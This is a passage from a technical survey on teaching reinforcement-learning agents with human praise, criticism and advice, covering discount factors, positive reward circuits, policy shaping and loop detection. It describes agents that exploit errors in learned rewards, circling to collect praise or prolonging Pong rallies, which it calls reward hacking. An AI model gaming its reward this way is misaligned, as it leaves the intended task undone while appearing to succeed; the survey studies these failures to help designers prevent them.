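Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which each trainer taught an agent that used the discount factor under test. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them to teach the grid-world robot to find water as fast as possible. They randomly assigned ten people to each of five discount factors: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Removing unusable sessions left 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 people in the groups. A session ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or made 300 moves.

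The robot recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per move, so it could pursue the current learned reward almost perfectly. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the discount factor rather than slow learning.

Robots with higher discount factors did worse. Knox and Stone used Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, to compare how many robots in each group reached the goal all five times. Robots with γ = 0 did significantly better than those with γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) or γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant (p = 0.44), but with ten people in one group and eight in the other, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

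Positive circuits explain a pattern in the feedback. Within each group, the robots that never reached the goal received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any that did. At higher discount factors, a lower ratio was enough to make a robot fail.

Knox and Stone then searched each person's learned reward for positive circuits, which are loops with a positive total reward. They found at least one in 35 of the 42, or 83.3%. (Their preview of the results gives 86.6%, which does not match these counts.) The seven people whose rewards contained no positive circuit had all given much more punishment than reward, and none of them had trained a robot with γ = 0, the most successful condition. All ten trainers in that condition had therefore created positive circuits, but their robots still learned the task. A positive circuit in a learned reward does harm only if the agent looks far enough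 ahead to exploit it.

### Praise as an incentive and praise as a message

A trainer who sees a robot going round in circles could presumably stop rewarding it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, investigated why people often don't. They distinguished between rewards given as incentives, which the teacher expects the learner to seek more of, and rewards given as messages that the learner has just done the right thing. Only teachers who think of rewards as incentives have a reason to avoid creating loops of behaviour that the learner can repeat for a net gain in reward.

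The task was to teach a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. The world had nine tiles, and the correct route took four steps. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move, and responded on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding and praise to a few treats (+1). They also said whether a dog would prefer certain combinations of punishments and rewards to getting nothing. Ho and colleagues used these answers to check whether a loop would be worthwhile for the dog by the teacher's own standards, and found at least one such loop for 36 of the 39 people. One six-move loop, which went along the path and back through the garden, earned the dog an average of 1.20.

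The people in this experiment gave about as much punishment as reward overall. A general bias towards praise can increase the reward an agent gets from a loop, but people can evidently create rewarding loops without that bias. They only have to praise each correct step and not punish the steps back enough to cancel out the praise.

Most people followed one of two patterns. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. The second pattern could mislead even an agent with γ = 0, because a step away from the house can earn as much as a step towards it.

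Teachers may withdraw their praise once the learner knows the task. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 37 people, who taught a dog that was programmed to improve whatever they did. On the eighth and last day, the dog walked the six-move loop, and 24 of the 37 still gave it more reward than punishment along the way. The 2019 paper added a longer version with 41 people, in which the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. By then the loop earned an average of 0.19, not significantly different from zero. So people do reduce their praise over time, but even in the longer version they were still rewarding the correct intermediate steps on the day of the loop.

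In the last three experiments, the learners responded to what people did. Each experiment had 180 people, and each person taught one of six learning programs. Four programs treated feedback as a reward to maximise, and two treated it as a message. In all three experiments, people taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but were significantly more successful at getting the learners that treated feedback as a message to complete the task. The reward-maximising learners tended to collect praise on the path without going into the house.

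In simulations, all four reward-maximising programs learned the task from an artificial teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path. But Ho and colleagues found no evidence that people reduced their praise for intermediate steps when a learner was exploiting it. In the first two experiments, some of the reward-maximising learners received slightly more praise. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent is behaving well because people aren't punishing it, or rely on live feedback to remove a loop.

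Random exploration did not solve the problem either. The reward-maximising learners did worse than the message-reading ones both in the first experiment, where learners departed from their learned policy on 20% of moves, and in the second, where they never did. Among the reward maximisers, those that started with optimistic estimates, which encourage exploration, were harder to teach than those that started with neutral ones. Learners that planned ahead with a map were also harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error. Ho and colleagues explain that the less successful learners were better at maximising reward, and so better at finding the loops. The effect of optimism was less consistent in the third experiment, in which the learner was a virtual child.

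A message-reading learner avoids loops because praise tells it something but is not worth collecting. It starts with a list of policies that the teacher might have in mind and assigns a probability to each one. After some history of moves and feedback h, it updates the probability of each candidate policy π by Bayes' rule:

P(π | h) ∝ P(h | π) × P(π)

Praise for a step along the path makes policies that include it more probable. If the dog goes back and earns the same praise again, it only becomes more confident about a step it already thought was right, so it has no reason to repeat the trip.

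In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that a learner should treat feedback from another person as information about how valuable an action is. In their example, a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences. If the student only wanted the praise, he would have no reason to keep writing that way once the mentor stopped reading his work. We expect him to continue because the praise taught him that clear writing is good.

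### Removing loops without adding exploration

The two ways of learning coincide when γ = 0. An agent that cares only about its next reward takes the move the teacher rates highest, as it would if it treated the rating as a message. The robot one cell short of the goal compares 1 for stepping forward with 0 for stepping back, and steps forward. It could gain from the loop only by accepting a lower-rated move now to get praise later, which an agent with γ = 0 never does. Setting γ = 0 works as long as the teacher gives the right move the highest rating in every state the agent visits.

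The disadvantage is that the teacher has to teach every move. The agent learns what to do in each cell but not what the moves are for, so it has little basis for choosing a move somewhere unfamiliar.

A designer who wants the agent to look further ahead can instead change how it treats the end of an episode. In the grid world, reaching the goal ends both the episode and the praise, so the agent has an incentive to delay. Knox and Stone removed that incentive by making the task a continuing one. When the robot reached the goal, it returned to the start, and its calculations treated everything that followed as part of the same session.

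Suppose the trainer again gives 1 for each correct move and 0 for a step back. A robot that repeatedly follows the correct route now earns 1 per move, for a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99. Circling next to the goal still earns an average of 0.5 per move, for a total of about 50, so the robot does best by finishing the route and starting again.

Making the task continuing also keeps a trainer's general tendency to praise from changing which policy is best. If a trainer adds a constant c to every reward, the return of every policy in a continuing task rises by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). In an episodic task, the agent collects the extra c on every move until the episode ends, so it gains more by taking longer to finish.

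Knox and Stone repeated the live experiment with the continuing version of the task, with 20 to 23 people in each group after exclusions. Robots with discount factors (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 were about equally successful, and those with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of reaching the goal all five times. Robots with γ = 1 did worst, although the difference from the γ = 0.99 group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). A discount factor of 1 is generally unsuitable for a task that never ends, because the total reward can grow without limit.

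The robots with γ = 0.99 also seem to have learned more about where the goal was. Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned the route and started them from ten cells off it. Of the 19 with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. When the researchers blocked the usual route, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1 and none at lower values. However, robots with different discount factors may also have had different amounts of practice in the cells off the route.

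Neither remedy makes the robot explore more. The loops appeared because the robot was maximising the wrong quantity, and changing that quantity removed them.

### Loops that reframing does not remove

Even in a continuing task, an agent will stay in a loop if the learned reward rates the loop at least as highly as the correct behaviour. For example, the Pong agent kept rallies going without scoring, even though Christiano and colleagues hid the end of each game from their Atari agents, which made Pong a continuing task from the agent's point of view. They attribute the rallies to changes in the agent's behaviour during training, which took it into situations that the early comparisons did not cover.

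The remedy in that case is to collect new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes. In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues asked for many comparisons at first and gradually fewer later, so that the reward model was good from the start but could still adapt. In the Atari games, they also trained the model on some comparisons before the agent began to learn, because an agent that starts with an untrained model may learn a bad policy that it can't unlearn.

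An agent can exploit reward errors even when its training method works well overall. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using both demonstrations and preferences. In seven of the games, the agents beat a program that only imitated the demonstrations, but the researchers reported some cases of reward hacking, another name for exploiting reward errors.

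If the reward favours a loop, a better search can make the agent's behaviour worse. Knox and Stone found signs of this when they added a black pit to the grid world, closer to the start than the goal was. Falling into the pit sent the robot back to the start. All the robots had γ = 0.99. Half used the original planner, which updates every cell, and half used a weaker one that simulates sequences of up to 40 moves from the robot's current cell, so nearby cells receive most of the updates. Each combination of planner and task type had 14 to 16 trainers.

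With the original planner, far more robots reached the goal ten times in the continuing task than in the episodic one (p < 0.0001). But in the episodic task, robots with the weaker planner were more successful than those with the original (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits.

In the continuing task, where reaching the goal usually earns the most reward, the weaker planner has the opposite effect. Knox and Stone compared the two planners in the grid world without the pit, with 22 trainers using the original planner and 19 using the weaker one. The median robot first reached the goal after about 70 moves with the original planner and 250 with the weaker one. With the weaker planner, the continuing task also lost its clear advantage over the episodic one, and the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the three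 measures of success.

Knox and Stone think the robots were getting stuck near places they had already visited. Every cell starts with an estimated value of 0. Praise raises the estimates for the cells around the robot, and distant cells look worse only because the planner has not updated them, so the robot stays where it is. The trainer can't reward moves near the goal that the robot never makes, so the learned reward for those moves stays uninformative too.

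This matters in practice because most tasks have too many states for a planner to update them all. Results from the 19 mountain-car models are consistent with this. When Knox and Stone made that task continuing, the car reached the top sooner at every discount factor (γ) from 0.3 upwards, by an average of 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99. However, its performance still kept getting worse as γ rose above 0.7. They recommended a low discount factor for practical applications until someone finds a way round the problem.

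Robots that get stuck in this way are good candidates for forced exploration, because they have missed a route that would earn more reward. Knox and Stone suggested starting the reward model with mildly optimistic predictions, but did not test this. They also warned against exploring too much. A robot that tries everything will repeatedly do things the trainer has just punished, and the trainer may lose patience and conclude that the robot can't learn.

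## Generalising feedback across similar situations

Feedback generalisation applies a judgement given in one situation to others that the learner treats as similar. This can make an agent explore while repeating fewer of the mistakes its trainer has already punished, because the agent can drop a criticised action where nobody has criticised it yet and try something else.

### Why criticism widens exploration and praise narrows it

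Suppose a trainer labels a left turn "bad", worth −1, in one cell of a grid world, and the learner gives a nearby cell a similarity of 0.6. The learner multiplies the two numbers and lowers its estimate for turning left in the nearby cell to −0.6. If the other moves there still have estimates of 0, a greedy agent tries one of them when it arrives. The learner's design therefore forces the agent to explore without making random moves.

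A "good" label has the opposite effect. It raises the estimate for turning left in the nearby cell to 0.6, while the untried moves stay at 0, so a greedy agent turns left there too until someone criticises the move. A single label for one move in one cell therefore stops the agent from trying alternatives in both cells.

Generalising feedback therefore widens exploration after criticism and narrows it after praise. This follows from how a greedy agent chooses actions, not from an experiment that compared the two effects. The difference matters because trainers tend to praise more than they criticise.

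Generalising praise can also extend a reward loop to cells where the trainer has never seen the robot. Suppose praise for stepping right in one cell lets the robot collect a net reward of 1 per lap by circling through that cell. If the praise spreads to the same move in the next cell with a similarity of 0.6, the robot can also earn 0.6 per lap there. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 removes the incentive to circle, but the robot still repeats the praised move instead of trying others.

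However, generalisation can also reduce noise without repeat visits. Suppose the agent visits five neighbouring cells once each, the same move is right in all of them, and each cell's label has an independent 30% chance of being wrong. A majority vote over the five labels is wrong only 16.3% of the time.

But if the move is bad in one of the five cells and the learner still gives all five labels equal weight, the vote is wrong for that cell about 73% of the time. Collecting more labels in every cell makes this worse, because labels from the four ordinary cells outnumber those from the odd one. By treating different situations as the same, the learner has created a bias that was not in the teacher's feedback.

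### Measuring similarity

A radial basis function calculates similarity from distance. Its most common form is

similarity = e^(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance between two states and σ is a width that the designer chooses. With σ = 1 cell, a label has a weight of 0.61 one cell away, 0.14 two cells away and 0.01 three cells away. With σ = 2, the weights are 0.88, 0.61 and 0.32.

The designer can see how far each label reaches and change this with a single number. However, distance is sometimes a poor guide to whether two situations need the same action. Cells on opposite sides of a wall may be only one cell apart, but the robot may need to move in opposite directions from them to reach the goal.

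A neural network can learn from the labels which features matter. It might learn, for example, that a wall on the left matters more than the robot's position on the map. However, designers do not directly control how far a label affects predictions for other situations. The network produces a prediction for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data.

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by discarding predictions that the network was unsure about. A human operator watched recordings of an agent playing Atari games and labelled actions and states good or bad. The researchers then trained a network with several output branches, called heads, using a different random sample of the labels for each. The agent received a bonus of 1 for taking the action that the heads together rated best, but only if the heads agreed closely enough.

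The measure of agreement is crude because it uses the standard deviation of the actions' index numbers, so heads that split between actions 1 and 2 appear to agree more than heads that split between 1 and 5. Still, the agent averaged about 180 points in Bowling, where a human expert scores about 150, and it matched the expert in Skiing. The agent also learned from the games' own scores, so these results don't show how much the confidence threshold contributed.

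A person's feedback can be inconsistent even when similarity is measured well. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) compared stretches of behaviour that a learned model placed close together, and found that the same person had rated some almost identical stretches very differently at different times. A learner that applies one of those ratings to many similar situations also applies the standard the person was using at that moment.

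### Keeping advice for later

An agent can store and reuse what a person tells it instead of fitting a model to labels. Researchers have mostly studied this with advice, in which the person recommends an action rather than judging one. A recommendation narrows exploration more than praise does, because it selects an action before the agent has tried any.

*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) lets users state where their advice applies. A user teaching a simulated car might give the rule "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right", which covers every state with an obstacle on the left. If the user later disagrees with a rule's recommendation, the program shows how the current state differs from the one in which the user created the rule. The user picks the difference that matters and adds an exception. This method, known as ripple-down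 rules, lets users narrow advice where it went wrong without having to understand the whole rule set.

Bignold and colleagues point out that an agent that always follows stored advice never gets the chance to discover a better action. To discard only the bad advice, the agent would need to know the solution already. They therefore use probabilistic policy reuse, in which the agent follows any stored advice with a probability that falls over time, and otherwise uses its own policy or explores.

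Another reason stored praise needs to expire is that an agent can keep using it to reward itself for a loop after the person has stopped praising that loop. Without stored praise, the extra reward would stop when the person stopped giving praise.

*Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Bignold and colleagues, 2022) measured how much effort rules can save. In a simulated driving task, an agent that received advice one state at a time needed 232 interactions with a simulated user. An agent that received rules needed two and drove about equally well. Both did better than an agent without advice.

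Cruz and colleagues also tested inaccurate advice in the mountain-car task. They used three simulated users:

| Simulated user | Advice that is correct | Steps on which advice is available |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 100% | 100% |
| Realistic | 94.87% | 47.316% |
| Pessimistic | 47.435% | 23.658% |

The realistic figures come from a trial with people reported in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022), and the pessimistic figures are half of those. Agents that stored and reused advice learned in fewer steps than agents that used it once, provided the user was accurate enough. The agents that reused advice needed the user on less than 1% of steps.

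That saving has a drawback when the advice is noisy. Once an agent had stored advice for a state, the simulated user never advised it in that state again. A single random mistake therefore stayed in the agent's memory with no later advice to correct it, and it acted like bias until it faded.

### Broad-persistent advice

Rules need conditions that a user can name, which is difficult when the state is an image or a set of continuous measurements. The agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice, and the user may not be able to describe which states are alike. Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021), in *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, grouped states automatically with k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into a chosen number of clusters. The agent stores each recommendation for the whole cluster and can reuse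 it in any state in that cluster when it has no fresh advice. The probability of reuse starts at 80% and falls by 5% at each step.

In the pseudocode, the agent looks up stored advice only when an ε-greedy rule would otherwise make it act at random. It follows the advice if the cluster has any and picks a random action if not. Stored advice therefore replaces exploration, which saves time if the advice is right but prevents the agent from finding the correct action if the advice is wrong.

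Nguyen and colleagues taught an agent to balance a pole on a cart, using the same three simulated users. With the realistic user, the agent that reused advice settled on a good policy about 100 episodes earlier than one that did not. The journal version, *Towards a Broad-Persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, reports an average reward of 183.65 with reuse and 178.9 without. The gain was larger in a simulated household navigation task, where the average reward rose from 451 to 616, but the researchers tested only the realistic user there.

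With the pessimistic user, neither agent could solve the pole-balancing task, and both did worse than an agent without advice. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to an advice accuracy of 23.658%, but their table gives that figure for how often advice was available and 47.435% for its accuracy. Both figures are below the 50% expected from choosing randomly between the task's two actions, so reusing the advice could not help.

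The clusters were also very coarse. Nguyen and colleagues used a standard procedure to set the number of clusters, which gave three for the pole and four for the household robot, whose state was a colour image. They warn that if an agent with so few clusters keeps advice for a long time, much of the reused advice will be wrong. Their agents kept advice only briefly, which limited these errors.

In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) replaced the clusters with a neural network. They first trained it to predict a teacher's actions from the last 16 states, so that it would represent situations similarly if they called for similar actions. The agent then took the five stored situations most similar to the current one, counting only those above a similarity threshold, and combined their recommended actions by majority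 vote or averaging. If the recommended actions differed too much, the agent ignored them.

The simulated adviser offered advice on half of all steps. In a task with a four-legged walking robot, whose state has 105 dimensions, k-means had produced only two clusters. Early in training, agents using the new method learned faster than agents using the clusters. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that some of this gain may come from the extra information the network received in advance about the teacher's actions.

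Lowering the similarity threshold made the walking robot reuse advice more often and learn faster at first. But later the agent kept averaging in advice that no longer suited its situation, and it failed to settle on a good policy. The best range of situations in which to reuse a piece of advice may therefore narrow as training goes on. Liang and Cruz suggest combining fewer memories over time or letting them fade faster, but did not test either idea.

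In another test, the adviser was right 90% of the time, and the new method was still as sensitive to its errors as other methods were. Better retrieval can find advice from a more similar situation, but it does not check whether the advice was correct.

### How much to trust each label

Policy shaping can weight feedback by its reliability. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Advise algorithm, which treats a label as evidence about which action is right, not as a reward. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on it.

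The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose each label is correct with probability C, independently of the others, and an action has received p "good" labels and n "bad" ones. If the action is good, the probability of those labels is C^p × (1 − C)^n. If it is bad, the probability is (1 − C)^p × C^n. Before seeing any labels, the agent considers the two possibilities equally likely, so the probability that the action is good is

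C^p (1 − C)^n / [C^p (1 − C)^n + (1 − C)^p C^n]

Dividing every term by C^n (1 − C)^n leaves a formula that depends only on the difference Δ = p − n:

P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and three more good labels than bad, this gives 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.985. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time, the correct figure is 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064), or about 0.771. An agent that assumes C = 0.8 for this teacher is far more certain than the evidence justifies.

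The agent combines the feedback with its own experience by multiplying probabilities:

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

Here π_R(a) is the probability of choosing action a according to the task reward, and π_F(a) is the probability according to the feedback. Griffith and colleagues assume that each state has exactly one best action, so in a state with two actions, praise for one counts equally against the other. If the agent's own experience favours neither, it tries the unpraised action 1.5% of the time when C = 0.8, compared with 22.9% at the correct value of 0.6. Overestimating C therefore prevents most of the exploration that could have exposed a mistake.

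Later versions allow several actions to be good in the same state, so an action without labels keeps a 0.5 probability of being good. Criticism of one action still makes the agent try alternatives much more often, while praise reduces how often it tries them by less. With C = 0.8, the agent tries the unlabelled action about 34% of the time after three net good labels for the other action, and 97% of the time after three net bad ones.

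Generalising feedback makes an agent more likely to trust it too much. Suppose a teacher is right 80% of the time, and a neighbouring state needs the same judgement 75% of the time. A label copied from one state to the other is right only 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the time. If the agent copies one label to three states, any mistake in the original appears in all the copies, so they are not independent labels.

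### What happened when the trust was wrong

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. They compared it with three methods that convert labels into numerical rewards or values. When the teacher labelled every move but was right only 55% of the time, Advise performed about as well as an agent that ignored the teacher. In Pac-Man, the other three methods did worse than that agent.

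One of the three methods, reward shaping, adds the feedback to the task reward. In Frogger, the researchers had to keep this extra reward small because imperfect feedback could otherwise trap the agent in an infinite loop. Pac-Man did not have this problem, because the ghost could force the agent out of repetitive movements.

Griffith and colleagues also gave Advise the wrong value of C. With a teacher who was right 80% of the time and labelled half of the moves, setting C to 0.55 made the feedback almost useless, while setting it to 1.0 slightly sped up learning. So excess trust is not always harmful, especially when repeated labels are mostly right. They nevertheless warn that it can lead to a worse policy, particularly when feedback is rare.

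The simulated teacher's errors were random, but *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) notes that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. In that case the labels are not independent, and the formula overstates certainty as they accumulate.

Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 people, who labelled the moves in recorded Pac-Man games. The researchers set C to 0.7. Over 1,000 games of learning, agents using the people's labels averaged scores of 462 on one board and 413 on another. Agents using a simulated teacher's labels averaged 444 and 372, and agents without a teacher averaged 426 and 354.

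The simulated teacher recognised only one winning strategy and labelled every other move bad, even those from other winning strategies. This bias discouraged useful exploration. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that the people did better because they approved of several good strategies. Their algorithm kept a separate count for each state and action, so the experiment did not test generalisation.

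### Deep Policy Shaping

*Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, combines policy shaping with a neural network that generalises labels. The method, Deep Policy Shaping, learns from labels and a task reward at the same time. The network predicts the probability that each action is optimal in the current state.

The loss function is the quantity that training tries to minimise. Let h be 1 for a good label and 0 for a bad one. If each label is correct with probability C, the likelihood of the label is

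L(y | h) = y C^h (1 − C)^(1−h) + (1 − y) C^(1−h) (1 − C)^h

and the loss is −log L(y | h). For a good label with C = 0.8, the likelihood simplifies to 0.2 + 0.6y. A network that is certain the action is bad has a likelihood of 0.2 and a loss of about 1.6. The usual loss for this kind of prediction would be infinite, so one false label could distort the network much more.

The loss also corrects for the expected errors when there are many labels. If a teacher is right 80% of the time, and 80% of the labels on similar actions are good, the labels are what we would expect if all those actions were optimal. The best prediction is therefore 1, whereas the usual loss would give 0.8. But this also makes the network overconfident when there are few labels. A single good label pushes the best prediction to 1, whereas the formula from Advise would give 0.8.

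Wei and colleagues recognised that the network could overfit noisy labels, so they made its influence fade. They restricted its predictions to the range from 0.5 − β to 0.5 + β, where

β = 0.5 × α^t

Here t is the number of steps so far and α is a number just below 1. At the start, the predictions can take any value from 0 to 1. With α = 0.99997, which gives the fastest fade in the experiments, the range narrows to 0.13 to 0.87 after 10,000 steps. After 100,000 steps it is 0.475 to 0.525, and the feedback hardly affects the agent's choices.

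The test task was Reacher, in which a simulated two-jointed arm has to reach a target. The arm had five possible actions, which were to turn either joint in either direction or to do nothing. Each episode lasted 50 steps, and the arm earned a reward of 1 on each step that it was within 0.015 units of the target and 0 otherwise. The simulated teacher was a program that had already learned the task. It labelled an action good if the action's estimated value was within 2.5% of the best available, and it gave one label every ten steps until step 10,000, or about 1,000 labels.

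Wei and colleagues compared three learners. The first was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values from the task reward alone. The second was Deep Policy Shaping, built on the same DQN. The third was DQN-TAMER, which Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *DQN-TAMER* for tasks with both a task reward and human feedback. DQN-TAMER adds a weighted prediction of the feedback to each action's weighted Q-value and chooses the action with the highest total. The weight on the feedback decreases over time.

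Arakawa and colleagues found that DQN-TAMER outperformed its baselines in maze and taxi tasks where a simulated observer gave feedback that could be delayed, random or cut off. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) cautions that this feedback may have been unrealistic, since people's feedback tends to be positively biased and to change with the agent's behaviour.

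In the Reacher experiments, the researchers randomly flipped 0%, 25% or 40% of the teacher's labels. They reported a tuned and an untuned result for each feedback method. The tuned result is the best of ten random settings, each run ten times. The untuned result is the average over 100 random settings, each run once. The table gives the area under the learning curve in millions, and a higher number means the agent collected more reward during training.

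| Correct labels | Settings | Deep Policy Shaping | DQN-TAMER | DQN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Best of 10 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 13.5 |
| 100% | Average of 100 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| 75% | Best of 10 | 15.6 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| 75% | Average of 100 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| 60% | Best of 10 | 14.4 | 15.0 | 13.5 |
| 60% | Average of 100 | 13.3 | 12.7 | 13.5 |

With perfect labels, Deep Policy Shaping significantly beat the plain DQN both with and without tuning. It significantly beat DQN-TAMER only without tuning.

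At 75%, the tuned version beat DQN-TAMER by 14.2%. Wei and colleagues report this difference as significant, although their overall test of the three methods narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). None of the untuned differences was significant.

At 60%, tuned DQN-TAMER significantly outperformed the plain DQN, but tuned Deep Policy Shaping did not. Without tuning, DQN-TAMER was significantly worse than using no feedback. Deep Policy Shaping was slightly worse than no feedback, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.70).

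The untuned results are the better guide to practice, because a designer can rarely ask people to repeat their feedback for dozens of trial settings. They suggest that Deep Policy Shaping helps when labels are accurate and does little harm when they are poor. However, the researchers always set C to the true share of correct labels, which a designer would have to estimate, so the experiment did not test the effect of setting C too high.

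It did not test bias either. The researchers flipped labels with the same probability in every state and for every action, so the errors were uniform noise, which a network can average out by pooling similar situations. If a teacher were wrong about every move near the target, the network could learn that consistent error and generalise it.

The experiment also can't show whether generalisation provides enough exploration by itself, because all three learners used Boltzmann exploration. The temperature started at 100 and was still about 67 when the feedback stopped, so the DQN's own choices were probably close to random.

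### Recognising and narrowing harmful generalisation

Harmful generalisation looks like other kinds of reward error. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) demonstrated it with an agent in a five-by-five grid. A simulated caregiver rewarded the agent for reaching a green square, and a neural network learned to predict that reward. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and the agent kept learning from the network's predictions.

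With enough training data, the predictions generalised well. Agents that had trained in grids with one obstacle kept improving in grids with five, and did about as well as agents that still received the caregiver's true reward. But when the researchers trained the network on only a twelfth of the data, the agent's predicted reward rose while the number of goals it reached fell. The agent learned to move in loops that never reached the green square. The caregiver made no errors, so the failure came from too little training data, not from noise or bias in the feedback.

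A designer who sees the same pattern can ask the teacher for fresh labels in the states where the agent is looping. If the labels contradict the learned reward, the learner has probably generalised earlier feedback too broadly. If they agree with it, the problem is probably in the feedback itself, and narrowing the generalisation won't help.

How to narrow the generalisation depends on the learner. With radial basis functions, the designer can reduce σ. With stored advice, they can raise the similarity threshold, use more clusters, add exceptions to a rule or let the advice fade sooner. With a neural network, they can collect labels in the disputed states or discard predictions on which the heads disagree. For agents that already have a reasonable policy, *CueLearner* (2025) describes limiting how far the learned feedback can move an action from the one the policy proposed.

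When feedback spreads to fewer similar states, the agent needs more labels and repeats a criticised move in more places before it learns to avoid it. A designer could keep some of the benefit of narrowing by spreading criticism further than praise, so that a "bad" label still prompts exploration nearby while a "good" label leaves the neighbouring states open. None of these experiments varied the spread of criticism and praise separately. The approach would also make false "bad" labels more harmful, because each one would steer the agent away from a good move in more states.

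## Triggering exploration when behaviour repeats or feedback stops

An agent that generalises feedback tries something new after criticism, but it can go on repeating whatever its trainer has praised. A repetition trigger is a rule that detects repeated behaviour and changes how the agent chooses actions, without waiting for criticism. The designer has to decide what to record, how much repetition to allow, how the agent should respond, and when it should go back to normal.

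### What to record and when to call it repetition

Suppose a robot in a grid world keeps circling a block of four cells by moving right, down, left and up. A program that checks only for repeated actions would also flag a robot walking down a long corridor, even though that robot is making progress. The program can tell the two apart if it records each action together with the state in which the robot took it. The robot in the corridor never makes the same move from the same cell, while the circling robot repeats the same four state–action pairs on every lap.

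Checking for repeated state–action pairs still causes false alarms if the state leaves out something important. A robot that carries cups to the kitchen one at a time goes through the same doorway on every trip. Unless the state includes the number of cups delivered, the robot will appear to be stuck in a loop.

A program can also search the robot's recent positions for short cycles, such as ABAB or ABCABC. This catches the whole loop, but only if the designer chose to check for loops of that length. Another option is to record observations, meaning what the environment returns after each action, to help judge whether a repeated action was useful. For example, refreshing a web page is useless if nothing has changed, but not if a new message has appeared.

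Recent projects have used all of these records. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) counted an agent's visits to each position in the opening of the video game Pokémon Red and searched its last 20 actions for patterns. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) proposed rules for a robot that plans routes on a grid, including a search for cycles of up to three positions. Two other projects studied agents that work through text. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counted state–action pairs, and *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) checked whether an action and its result had both occurred earlier in the run.

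Applied to the circling robot, these rules would respond at very different times.

| Rule | First response to the four-step loop |
|---|---|
| Same action and same observation as before (Chen and colleagues) | On the 5th move |
| State–action pair already executed twice (Yu and colleagues) | Before the 9th move |
| More than three visits to one position (Mudireddy and Patibandla) | After the 12th move, if the start counts as a visit |
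| Cycle of up to three positions (Howard) | Never, because the cycle has four |

Triggering exploration early wastes fewer moves but interrupts more useful repetition. In Chen and colleagues' main test, 35.5% of a language model's actions exactly repeated an earlier one, and about three in ten of those repeats returned something new. A rule that recorded only actions would have wrongly flagged each of these useful repeats.

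Recording only observations would not have worked well either. When the agent could see its full history, it was less likely to fail on tasks in which a different action returned something it had already seen, with odds of failure about 0.69 times those of other tasks. The odds of failure were 1.62 times as high for tasks with an exact loop, and 2.00 times as high for tasks in which a repeated action returned something new. So repeating an action can be a sign of trouble even when it returns something new, perhaps because agents check things more often when a task is hard.

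Repetition is also useful when human feedback is noisy, because an agent has to repeat a move to collect enough labels to average out the noise. A trigger that fires after two attempts interrupts this after two labels. A designer could avoid the problem by counting only repeats that leave the learned reward unchanged.

### Why leaving a loop is not enough

One simple response is to raise ε, the probability of a random action under the ε-greedy rule. The circling robot has four actions, and a random pick selects the greedy one a quarter of the time, so it departs from the loop with probability ¾ε on each move. Over a full lap,

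P(leaves the loop) = 1 − (1 − ¾ε)⁴

With ε = 0.1, the robot has a 26.8% chance of leaving the loop on each lap. If the trigger raises ε to 0.5, the chance rises to 84.7%, so the robot will usually leave on its first or second lap.

However, a single random move is unlikely to take the robot anywhere useful. Suppose something worth finding is three cells away in a straight line, and greedy choice would turn the robot back at every step. The robot has to pick the right move at random three times in a row. With ε = 0.5 and four possible moves, the chance is (0.5/4)³, or about 0.2%. If the robot instead picks one direction at random when exploration is triggered and keeps to it for three moves, the chance is 25%.

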